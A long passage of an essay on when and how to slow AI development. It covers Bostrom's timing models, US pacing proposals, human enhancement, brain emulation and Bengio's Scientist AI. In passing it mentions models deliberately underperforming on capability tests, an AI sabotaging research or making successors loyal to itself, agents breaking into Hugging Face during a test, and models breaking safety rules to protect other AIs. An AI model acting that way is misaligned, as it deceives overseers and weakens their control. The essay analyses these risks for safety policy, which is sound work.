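But the view has strange consequences. People in 1900 also faced death within a few decades. If someone had offered them a machine with a 90 percent chance of ending humanity and a 10 percent chance of letting them live for 1,400 years, they should have used it according to Bostrom's formula. Almost everyone alive today would then probably never have existed, and most people would think that this should have counted against using the machine.

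People care about their children and grandchildren, which is a reason to wait. Bostrom thinks this may roughly cancel out, because people also care about their parents and grandparents, who have less time left, which is a reason to hurry. That may be right for relatives who are already alive, but his argument doesn't cover a wish for grandchildren who aren't born yet, or for humanity to continue after one dies. Neither wish has an equivalent that favours hurrying.

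Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives future people equal weight and reaches a very different conclusion. Delaying technology does harm on this view too, because it postpones a time when far more people could be living good lives, but even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. Suppose civilisation could last for a billion years at a steady level of welfare. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of that future, so it would be worth accepting to raise the chance of survival by slightly more than one percentage point. Deaths during a 30-year wait would still be bad, but the loss would be tiny compared with what humanity could lose.

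The two papers don't contradict each other, because they start from different values. When Bostrom posted the newer one online, he wrote that he had originally planned to include the best timing for reducing existential risk as well, and that choosing the best date overall would mean considering other important factors. In the November interview, according to NOWnews' *人類有望活到1400歲？*, he similarly described the possible gain in lifespan as one consideration among many. He said that a slower transition to advanced AI might be safer, but that millions of people die for every year of delay.

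Someone who gives some weight to both views can choose a wait of about ten years instead of launching immediately or waiting 30. Even with Bostrom's exaggerated death rate, a ten-year wait reduces the expected years of life of people alive today by only 9 percent and achieves most of the reduction in humanity's risk. With the actual death rate, about ten years is the best wait for people alive today. In this example, the two views conflict mainly over waiting a further 20 years, which would lower humanity's risk by another 4.4 percentage points while more than a billion people died.

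## If development is slowed, at what stage should that happen?

The value of a month's delay depends on how much researchers can learn from the AI they have and how dangerous the next step is. Both usually increase as AI improves, which is a reason to save most of the delay for late in development. But people who plan to slow down late may find that they can't, or that the danger has already arrived.

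### Bostrom's multiphase model

In the later part of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate and divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI they could deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and full deployment.

During Phase 1, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions, raise its capabilities slowly while looking for faults, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall". The burst fades because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

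This table shows the rates he uses in one version of the model. The last two columns apply them to an AGI that has a 20 percent launch risk when it first becomes available:

| Part of the pause | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk at the end | Average fall per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 1.7 points |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% | 0.3 points |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% | 0.04 points |
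| After that | 2% | Falls very slowly | 0.01 points at first |

In Bostrom's example, a month at the start of the pause removes about forty times as much risk as a month two years later. He chose the rates to illustrate the idea, and when he posted the paper online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

He then works out the best pause for people alive today, assuming that they discount the future by 3 percent a year, expect life to be twice as good after a successful launch, and are slightly cautious. In the next table, each column heading is the risk if a launch happened today. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives.

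| AGI becomes available | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The same few pause lengths recur because research slows sharply after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, which makes those natural times to stop waiting. The pauses are shorter when AGI comes later, since research has already removed some of the risk by then. They also shrink if the world becomes more dangerous in the meantime. If the death rate doubles once AGI is available, Bostrom's best pause for a 20 percent risk falls from 1.3 years to under seven months.

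The length of the pause could depend on test results. In another version of the model, people don't know how dangerous the AGI is, but they test it each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment, so a very dangerous system fails most of its tests, while a system with a 10 percent risk usually passes. If AGI arrives in five years and risk falls by 10 percent a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average launch risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In a different scenario, good test results let people launch about two years sooner, at a slightly higher average risk. People are better off in both cases because they wait longer to launch dangerous systems than safe ones.

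### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom argues that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down while they scale it up and deploy it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also thinks the later delay is easier to choose, because the arrival of AGI depends mostly on technical difficulty and competition, whereas a few company leaders or officials might decide how long to wait before deploying it.

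The model supports the second half of the slogan better than the first. In one case, AGI is five years away and launching today would carry a 50 percent risk. If people could get AGI immediately, the best plan in the model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, at a risk of about 26 percent. If they waited the five years and then paused for 1.3 years, the risk would be about 20 percent. Hurrying to AGI makes the launch more dangerous, and it is worthwhile in the model only because fewer people die of other causes before the launch and the benefits come sooner.

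How long the pause should be also depends on whose interests count. If people cared only about humanity's survival and faced a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, then with the rates in the first table and a 20 percent risk when AGI arrives, they would wait about 33 years under the timing rule instead of 1.3. The first 1.3 years of waiting would still be by far the most valuable.

A more serious problem is that the model includes no risk before launch. In it, researchers can study an AGI for months or years without it escaping, sabotaging their work or helping someone build a weapon. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so it isn't safe to assume that danger begins with deployment. With these numbers, if keeping an AGI in the laboratory carried a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each month, the first few months of research might barely be worth the risk, but the following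 year would not.

A commenter on Bostrom's paper calls this approach "the Tokyo Drift strategy", after the street-racing film, because it means accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The comparison is a little unfair, since Bostrom wants developers to slow down when they see what problems remain, but it does illustrate the main practical difficulty, that someone has to be able to stop.

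### Pausing with all computing power for customers

Governments would need rules that slow development at the right stage. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggests four ways to pace AI development within the United States. The group spent less than a week on them and describes them as tentative.

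Its simplest proposal is a temporary pause. Companies could use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers, and would have to leave idle whatever they couldn't sell. They could still earn money but couldn't train better models. The group sees this as a stopgap until regulators have something more precise. A pause adds time only at the capability level AI has reached when the pause begins, so it is useful if the government acts late in takeoff and mostly wasted if it acts much too early.

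A company could prepare for the pause by generating a large stock of training data. It could also have a customer generate data with its models and send it back. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and would rely on auditors and whistleblowers to catch cheating. Engineers could still legally find cheaper ways to run models, which would speed up progress after the pause.

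### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

Under the second proposal, companies would use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. They could use the remaining 5 percent to make AI more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would also improve capability about as much as another 5 percent would, so capability would improve about as much as if companies used 10 percent for capability research.

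The publication requirement is meant to prevent companies from passing off capability research as safety research. A regulator would struggle to tell them apart, because much research is both. But a company that had to publish its code and results would pay for any capability research itself and share the benefits with its rivals. Companies might protect their best code by keeping it out of the experiments, however, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules were working.

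Most of the time gained would come at fairly low levels of capability, which the group considers the wrong stage. The gain probably falls there because a fixed share slows each part of takeoff by a similar factor, and the early parts take longest. If the first half of takeoff would normally take 15 months and the second half 3 months, halving the speed adds 15 months to the first half and only 3 to the second.

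Regulators could measure capability and change the shares if AI improved too quickly, but this would give companies a reason to train their models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on AI research tasks, which should reveal hidden abilities, and by using AI to search companies' research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

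### Using only older models for AI research

The third proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still release newer models to customers, but couldn't immediately use them to help build their successors.

This rule adds time late in takeoff. When progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, so researchers lose little by using it. If AI made a year's worth of today's progress every month, a nine-month-old model would be nine years behind at today's pace, and having to use it would slow research drastically. In practice, the rule should stop progress from becoming that fast. People who doubt that AI will ever speed up research this much could accept the rule, since it would barely slow research if they were right.

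The rule would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or make the next model loyal to itself. Customers would often use a model before the company's own researchers could use it to develop AI, which would give everyone else more time to notice its abilities.

Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model counted as AI research. An exemption for safety research would help researchers but give companies a way around the rule. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post adds that it is hard to say when training ends. Companies often keep training a model after its release, so one might claim that a greatly improved version was still the old model. The same reader worries that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment.

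### Capping the risk per month

The AI Futures Project thinks the best system would limit risk directly, though it would also be the hardest to run. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe in a coming period. The government would average their estimates and could require each company to keep its average below, for example, 1 percent a month.

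A company could then move quickly while it had good evidence that its work was safe, and would have to slow down otherwise. Most of the added time should come late in takeoff, when the risk is highest and AI is most useful for safety research. The cap would also reward precautions other than slowing down. For example, a company could use an AI design that was ten times less efficient but safer, or withdraw a model it caught misbehaving.

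This depends heavily on the assessors. Companies would press them for lower estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. Bias would be hard to prove, because nobody can check a forecast of extinction against the result. The minimum shares are harder to abuse, because an auditor can measure how much computing power goes to customers. The cap might also lead companies to neglect research that makes AI safer only in the long run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, still finds the cap the most interesting of the four ideas and suggests adding a minimum share for safety research.

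In the group's worked example, takeoff begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 1.5 years and carries a 75 percent chance that AI permanently takes control from humans. With the cap, the United States could reduce the risk to around 40 percent while staying ahead of China. If three companies share the risk, each may cause about 1 percent a month.

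These are illustrative judgements, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The arithmetic also seems to be off. With three companies each at 1 percent a month, the total after 18 months is 42 percent, which is close to the target. But the cap is meant to slow takeoff. If it added a year, the total would be about 60 percent, and each company would have to stay below about 0.6 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent.

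A monthly cap doesn't limit the total, because a company can stay under it and keep adding risk for as long as takeoff lasts. Regulators could avoid the problem by giving each company a fixed amount of risk for the whole of takeoff. In this example it would be about 16 percent, which is a shocking number for a government to approve. (The Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per aircraft flight-hour.)

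### The case for slowing late

As in Bostrom's model, later AI can do more of the safety research and gives researchers better evidence. The AI Futures Project's international plan would therefore pause development in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top experts, rather than at today's level, according to Rodriguez and Cox's description for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

An early pause could also make people less willing to try another if they see no concrete results from it. The researcher Tom Davidson, like Amodei, thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing. For the same total delay, he would rather slow development than stop it, because researchers could then deal with alignment problems as they came up.

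Early pauses may make takeoff faster. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* considers a pause that mostly slows software progress. Developers could then start takeoff with more hardware and run more automated AI researchers at once. This form of the overhang problem is a reason to limit hardware as well or to keep early slowdowns mild.

### The case for slowing early

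Katja Grace argues in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) that agreeing on a pause and carrying it out will take time, and AI will keep improving in the meantime. People may also start too late, since nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are. By the time everyone is confident that a model could cause a catastrophe, it may already be in use.

The legal work alone could take years. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could start pacing companies almost immediately, but one reader points out that no existing law clearly allows this, and estimates that a new law and the rules to enforce it would take four to six years. The group's members' median forecasts for fully automated coding range from 2027 to 2030, so the rules would probably arrive too late. Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as another reader replies, but such a law would still need trained auditors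 and tested ways of measuring computing power.

Stopping may also become harder as AI improves, for several reasons given in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026). AI that can do most people's jobs will be worth an enormous amount of money, so companies will lobby hard against a pause. If it can speed up safety research, it can probably speed up capability research even more. One person with such an AI might do work that now takes a team of experts, so secret research would be much harder to detect. AI may also have changed society so much by then that plans made today no longer work.

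Dickens admits that job losses could have the opposite effect by making the public angry enough to demand a pause. This seems quite possible, but counting on it would be risky because AI could become dangerous inside a laboratory before it puts many people out of work.

The late strategy also depends on nothing terrible happening earlier. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that people need enough time at each stage to make sure that the AI they build next won't destroy humanity. A long pause at the end won't help if they have already failed at an earlier stage. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly suggests creating artificial gaps after each large step in capability. Human slowness used to leave several months between new models, which gave people time to test them and improve their defences, but automated research could remove that time.

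### Weighing early against late

Bostrom's numbers give a rough idea of how likely a late pause must be to happen for it to be worth waiting for. If the launch risk is 20 percent, a year's delay before AGI lowers it by 1 or 2 percentage points, depending on which of his rates applies, while the first year of delay after AGI arrives lowers it by about 8.6 points. Someone who could have only one of these years should therefore choose the later one if it has at least about a 12 to 23 percent chance of happening.

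But an early slowdown can change the chance of a late pause. If practice raised the probability of a late one-year pause from 30 to 50 percent, it would remove another 1.7 points of risk on average, about as much as the early year removes directly. If the early year made people tired of pausing and lowered the probability from 50 to 30 percent, most or all of its benefit would disappear. One commenter on Grace's *AI pause the case for ASAP* considers these two effects about equally likely.

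During the COVID-19 pandemic, which other commenters discuss, governments learned how to develop vaccines very quickly, but many people came to resent the restrictions. A slowdown in AI research would disrupt most people's lives far less than a lockdown, so it might cause less resentment. It could still lose support if it cost a lot and had no visible benefit.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding. Some of its members clearly favour starting it now, while others expect little or no benefit from doing so. They all support trying moderate measures immediately, particularly a minimum share of 5 to 20 percent for published safety research. A reason to start early is that such a trial would give auditors practice and produce some safety research even if takeoff turned out to be many years away.

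## Could other technologies be made ready before superintelligence?

Delay and acceleration change when superintelligence arrives. People can also try to develop other technologies before then. Better vaccines, ways to make researchers more intelligent, or digital copies of human brains might each make the transition safer if they came first.

### Changing the order of inventions

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the term "differential technological development" for holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In biology, for example, Bostrom wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and slower work on biological weapons.

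Making one technology ready before another is different from speeding up or slowing down technology in general. Suppose a new biological weapon will become possible in 2035 and a defence against it in 2040. Delaying all technology by three years moves the dangerous period to 2038–2043 but doesn't shorten it. Doubling the speed of all progress cuts it to two and a half years. Bringing only the defence forward by five years removes it.

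The effect of speeding up AI alone is less clear. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, built a simple model from a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 percentage points from AI. If safe AI would end the other dangers, developing it a year earlier avoids about 0.16 points of risk. If 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, losing one of those years adds about 0.125 points, so hurrying helps slightly. If 15 years of research would halve it, hurrying does slightly more harm than good. Speeding up vaccine research avoids this trade-off because it doesn't reduce the time available for AI safety research.

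Bostrom preferred changing the order in which technologies are developed to banning them. He argued that somebody will probably develop a sufficiently valuable technology despite a ban, and that a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this is too dismissive, because locks on a house are worth having even if they won't stop a determined burglar. Bostrom was also writing mainly about technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. Training advanced AI takes huge numbers of chips, and Nielsen points out that one company, ASML, has an effective monopoly on advanced photolithography, a key step in chipmaking. AI may therefore be easier to hold back than many of the technologies Bostrom had in mind, at least while it needs so much hardware.

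### Human enhancement

Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the development of advanced AI and then make some people clever enough to solve alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they argue that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from a merely convincing one, much as alchemists kept believing they could make gold. This does little harm in most fields, because people learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity wouldn't survive a failure with superintelligence. People a step or two beyond Einstein might learn to notice their rationalisations and expect an idea to work only when it would, and they would start with ordinary human motives.

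That would take a very large improvement in human intelligence. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi aims for many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above average. That is 105 IQ points above average, a level about one person in a trillion would reach by chance.

Companies already sell a much weaker form of enhancement to parents who use IVF (Stein, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, 2026). A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up thousands of small genetic effects to predict traits such as intelligence, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Nucleus Genomics claims that the best of ten embryos will have an IQ about 7 points higher than an average one (Freedom Bunker, *AI Designer Babies?*, 2026), but a 2019 study in *Cell* put the gain at about 3 points. Many couples get only two or three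 viable embryos from each round of IVF (Exame, *QI antes do nascimento?*, 2026), so their gain would be smaller.

The scores themselves are also in doubt. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that the scores pick up some effects that aren't biological, because genetically similar people often live in the same places and have similar incomes. Nucleus tested its score on siblings, which should remove much of this problem, but all of them had European ancestry. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. Even if Nucleus's figure of 7 points is right, it is only a fifteenth of Tsvi's target.

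Larger gains would need much stronger selection. Tsvi starts from a genetic score that explains 12 percent of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35. If scientists could raise an embryo's score by ten standard deviations, through gene editing or repeated selection among cells in a laboratory, its expected IQ would rise by at least a third as many standard deviations, or about 50 points. This is roughly half the target, so scientists would also need scores that predict IQ better, or exceptional parents. The estimate is also a bold extrapolation, because nobody has ever had a score that high. The main technical obstacle is that an engineered cell needs the right epigenetic state (the chemical marks that control which genes are active) to grow into a healthy baby, and scientists don't fully understand how to produce it.

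AI could speed up the biological research behind genetic enhancement, but it can't do much to shorten the time an enhanced child needs to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimates that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. Even an advocate's *FAQ* on genetic enhancement describes it as almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. According to Axios, the AI Futures Project proposed a delay lasting until 2040, when a child born next year would be about 13.

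Enhancing adults would avoid this wait, but the *FAQ* suggests that the methods could take decades to develop. Each experiment on an adult brain would probably take months or years, whereas geneticists can learn from billions of people already alive. Tsvi's optimistic limit on the gain from editing genes in adult brains is two or three standard deviations. Brain implants would probably need over a million connections to make a major difference, and current ones have fewer than 10,000.

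The *FAQ* still makes a reasonable case for starting now. Suppose AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, and enhanced people could prevent a catastrophe if they were ready first. Making them ready in 40 years instead of 50 lowers the risk by 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, the gain is about 1 point, and at 20 percent, only about 0.01 points. The *FAQ* doubts that AGI is so close, partly because AI may do little to speed up the most important research. METR's finding that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress makes that doubt harder to sustain.

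A long pause would solve the timing problem but not the more basic problem that cleverer people might also build dangerous AI sooner. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects arguments against human intelligence amplification (HIA) to test the case for it, warns that enhancement would particularly help theoretical AI research, which depends on difficult ideas. People can do this research on ordinary computers, so governments would find it much harder to restrict than large data centres. Enhancement would speed up regulation less, because regulation depends more on persuading people and negotiating rules than on brilliance.

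Suppose that, under a pause, alignment would take 60 years to solve and theorists would find a way around the restrictions in 40. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, the times would fall to 30 and 20 years, and dangerous AI would still come first. For alignment to be solved first, enhancement would have to speed it up more than one and a half times as much as it sped up capabilities research. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, accepted that enhancement would bring AI sooner, but thought it was probably worthwhile to have more competent people in charge.

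Yudkowsky and Soares think a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment. They therefore think the shutdown has to come first, and don't claim that enhancement could outpace AI companies. They admit that the plan might not work and that an enhanced group could try to seize power, though they think careful selection and well-designed institutions could manage that danger. They also want other approaches explored.

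### Brain emulation

Yudkowsky and Soares have also considered uploading (brain emulation) as a form of enhancement, according to a comment on MIRI's 2024 strategy. Bostrom describes how it might work. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them through microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer.

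*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might copy the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would have the memory or know that it was missing. The same difference matters for values, because an imitation could express kind opinions without the motives that make a person act kindly.

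Brain emulation is still a long way from copying a human. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to reconstruct, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Researchers also need to know how the neurons behave, but nobody has yet recorded every electrical pulse from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. A commenter on Tsvi's survey cites a prediction market that gave emulation a 48 percent chance by 2039, which seems very optimistic. Someone replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away.

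Partial success at brain emulation might be worse than failure. Bostrom warns that brain research would probably lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without copying any particular person, before it produced even a crude emulation. Such an AI wouldn't inherit anyone's values, and its builders might not understand it well. Today's AI already uses neural networks, so this research may add little danger in the present race. The danger would be far greater during a long pause, when the research could provide a new way to build AGI while the usual one was closed. But emulation probably needs such a pause if it is to arrive before superintelligence.

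Even full success might not end the danger, because somebody could still build superintelligent AI afterwards. *Superintelligence 27* gives some reasons why this second transition might be safer. Many fast-thinking emulations would already exist to supervise the new AI, and the gap in ability between them and the AI would be smaller. The group that developed emulation might also have a long enough lead to work on AI without much pressure from rivals. But people are not always kind, and an emulation might be able to do useful work before it was accurate enough to preserve a person's values.

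Suppose going straight to superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If developing emulation first carries an 8 percent risk and the later move to AI carries 10 percent, the total is 17.2 percent, a modest improvement. But if there is also a 30 percent chance that brain research produces neuromorphic AI first, and neuromorphic AI carries a 30 percent risk, the total rises to 21 percent. Bostrom likewise thought emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that its overall effect was unclear once he included the second transition, from emulation to AI. He saw a better case for promoting emulation if it and AI were likely to arrive at about the same time, which no longer looks likely.

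### Defensive technology and AI tools

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports "d/acc" (defensive acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as secure software and better defences against disease. The Intelligence Curse supports this approach on political grounds. It argues that a catastrophe caused by AI could lead governments to take sweeping powers that they would never give back, so people who care about liberty should want technology that prevents such a catastrophe.

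Defence can work alongside AI development because some of it is useful quickly. This table shows the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived when each technology is ready, for three guesses about how likely AGI is to arrive in any given year:

| Technology | Time until ready | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new AI forecasting tool | 2 years | 90% | 81% | 64% |
| Brain emulation in 2039 | 13 years | 51% | 25% | 5% |
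| Enhanced researchers born now | 25 years | 28% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Enhanced researchers born in ten years | 35 years | 17% | 3% | 0.04% |

The two-year estimate for a forecasting tool is a guess, but developers can build one from existing models and improve it as the models improve. The row for researchers born now is optimistic, because nobody can yet produce the strong enhancement they would need.

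Defence can also provide one of the main benefits of speed without the need to rush. In the earlier example of a four-year stage that ends in a launch, crossing the stage in two years cut the total risk from 16.9 percent to 13.5 percent, as long as the launch didn't become more dangerous. Defences that halved the stage's yearly hazard would achieve the same reduction and leave all four years for safety research.

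*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, explains why people may also need help with decisions. Forethought expects AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People can't think or negotiate ten times as fast just because technology is advancing that quickly. Forethought therefore suggests building AI tools now that help people work out what is true, make deals and reach good decisions. For example, a forecasting tool could warn a government that models would soon be able to help design a pathogen, and a negotiating tool could look for terms that two rival governments would accept.

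In March 2025 Forethought still described these tools as something people could start building and testing. Institutions also need time to adopt them, and officials may be reluctant to trust an AI's advice in a crisis if they have never used it.

Biological defences take longer to develop, because AI speeds up thinking more than physical work. Suppose a vaccine takes three months to design and another twelve to test and manufacture. An AI that designs it in a day only cuts the total from 15 months to about 12. Sensors and stockpiles of protective equipment can help before a vaccine is ready, but people have to build them before the outbreak.

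It can be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Nielsen gives the example of Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, which could have made an American first strike more tempting by protecting the United States from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who gives it only to their own side. Bostrom's 2002 paper included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it would help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it this way now. An AI system that models viruses well enough to design vaccines might also help someone make a weapon. Nielsen recommends that several independent groups assess each technology and reassess it as circumstances change. This seems sensible, though it would slow the work down.

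A more serious limitation is that these defences mostly protect against human attackers and fairly weak AI. Vaccines and secure software might not stop a misaligned superintelligence, which could attack in a way nobody had prepared for. Tools for forecasting and negotiation could still reduce that danger by helping governments foresee it and agree to wait.

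## Could a different kind of AI avoid the dangerous stage?

Some researchers would rather build a different kind of AI than prepare defences against a misaligned superintelligence. They want one that could help cure diseases and speed up science without becoming an autonomous general system that people might be unable to stop.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI is dangerous in this way only if it combines intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. A chess program has the goal of winning, but its intelligence is limited to chess and it can only move pieces. Removing any one of the three properties should prevent most ways of losing control. Narrow tools lack broad intelligence, and a purely predictive AI would lack goals. A cap on capability would leave an AI with all three properties but keep it from becoming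 too intelligent.

### Narrow tools and AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler pointed out that people mostly want AI to do particular jobs, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Companies could meet this demand with many specialised services, each with a limited task and budget. Some services would help engineers build better services, so AI could improve very quickly without any single system being in charge. Together, the services might do everything people want from a superintelligence.

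Specialised AI already works well in some fields. Bengio and colleagues give protein-structure prediction as the best-known example. They also count self-driving cars as narrow agents, since a car decides how to steer but can do little else. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says he wants his team at Microsoft to build "domain-specific superintelligence" instead of a system that can improve itself endlessly.

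Narrow tools are much less convenient than agents, because someone has to pass work from one tool to the next and check it. If a job has 100 steps and a person spends three minutes approving each one, the approvals alone take five hours. An agent might finish the whole job in minutes, so companies that use agents will tend to outcompete companies that don't.

A more basic problem is that developers have found general ability easier to produce than Drexler's proposal might suggest. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, traces a very wide range of abilities to a single kind of progress, getting better at predicting text. As OpenAI's models improved at this, they gained powerful new abilities in both mathematics and cybersecurity, so a company that wants only mathematical ability may also get a model that can hack.

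Developers can make a narrow model by training it to copy a general one on a single subject. But someone has to build the general model first, which means facing whatever danger comes with it. Narrow systems might also collude. And if someone linked a planning service, a coding service and a payment service with a short program, the result would be much like a general agent.

Narrow tools don't stop anyone from building general agents, so on their own they can at most postpone the dangerous stage. But they could make a long postponement much less harmful. If narrow medical AI prevented a fifth of the world's 62 million yearly deaths, delaying superintelligence by a year would result in at most about 50 million extra deaths.

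### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, and it would have no goals of its own.

Bengio worries that language models pick up human drives such as self-preservation when they learn to imitate human writing, and that training on people's ratings teaches them to please people instead of telling the truth. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation may explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, even though protecting them doesn't help with the user's task.

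Scientist AI would treat what people write as evidence. If a thousand websites claim that a herbal remedy cures colds, its training data would record only that the websites made the claim, and it would have to work out why. Suppose it starts with a 10 percent probability that the remedy works, and that sellers would praise the remedy whether or not it worked. The thousand claims then leave the probability at 10 percent. Now suppose a clinical trial would find a benefit 80 percent of the time if the remedy worked and 5 percent of the time if it didn't. A positive trial raises the probability to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64 percent.

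The training would also ignore what happens after the AI gives an answer. A forecaster who earns a bonus for correct forecasts could profit by influencing the events they forecast. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so its training would never reward it for influencing events. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this property consequence invariance.

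Some predictions can still be self-fulfilling. A forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on it, while a forecast that it will survive could keep customers calm, so either forecast might turn out to be correct. One solution is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Another is to let a separate program choose between the forecasts using explicit rules. Somebody still has to decide what the rules should favour, but rules are much easier to audit than a neural network.

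### What the safety proof covers

In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. They call a predictor dangerous if using it would make some serious harm too likely even with a safety check on its answers. The limit is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly generated predictors with similar training scores. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

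They expect R to be tiny because the disasters they have in mind would usually require a predictor to underestimate the danger in many answers, in ways that fitted together. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards this pattern of errors.

But nobody has measured either number. The argument could fail if networks that plan towards goals are unusually good at prediction, because dangerous networks might then be common among the most accurate ones. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would still have to distort its safety answers, which would worsen its training score. This is a good reply if the planner distorts many answers, but a planner that distorted only a few crucial ones would lose very little accuracy on average.

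The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, several predictors working together, or agents that people build on top of a predictor. Its measure of danger also depends on what a predictor could infer from its data, so the proof offers no protection against a hazard that the data gave no reason to expect.

The full system doesn't exist yet. For example, the paper sets out requirements for turning raw text into labelled claims, but no finished method. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In September 2026 it secured C$300 million from two governments, partly for more computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

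### Turning a predictor into an agent

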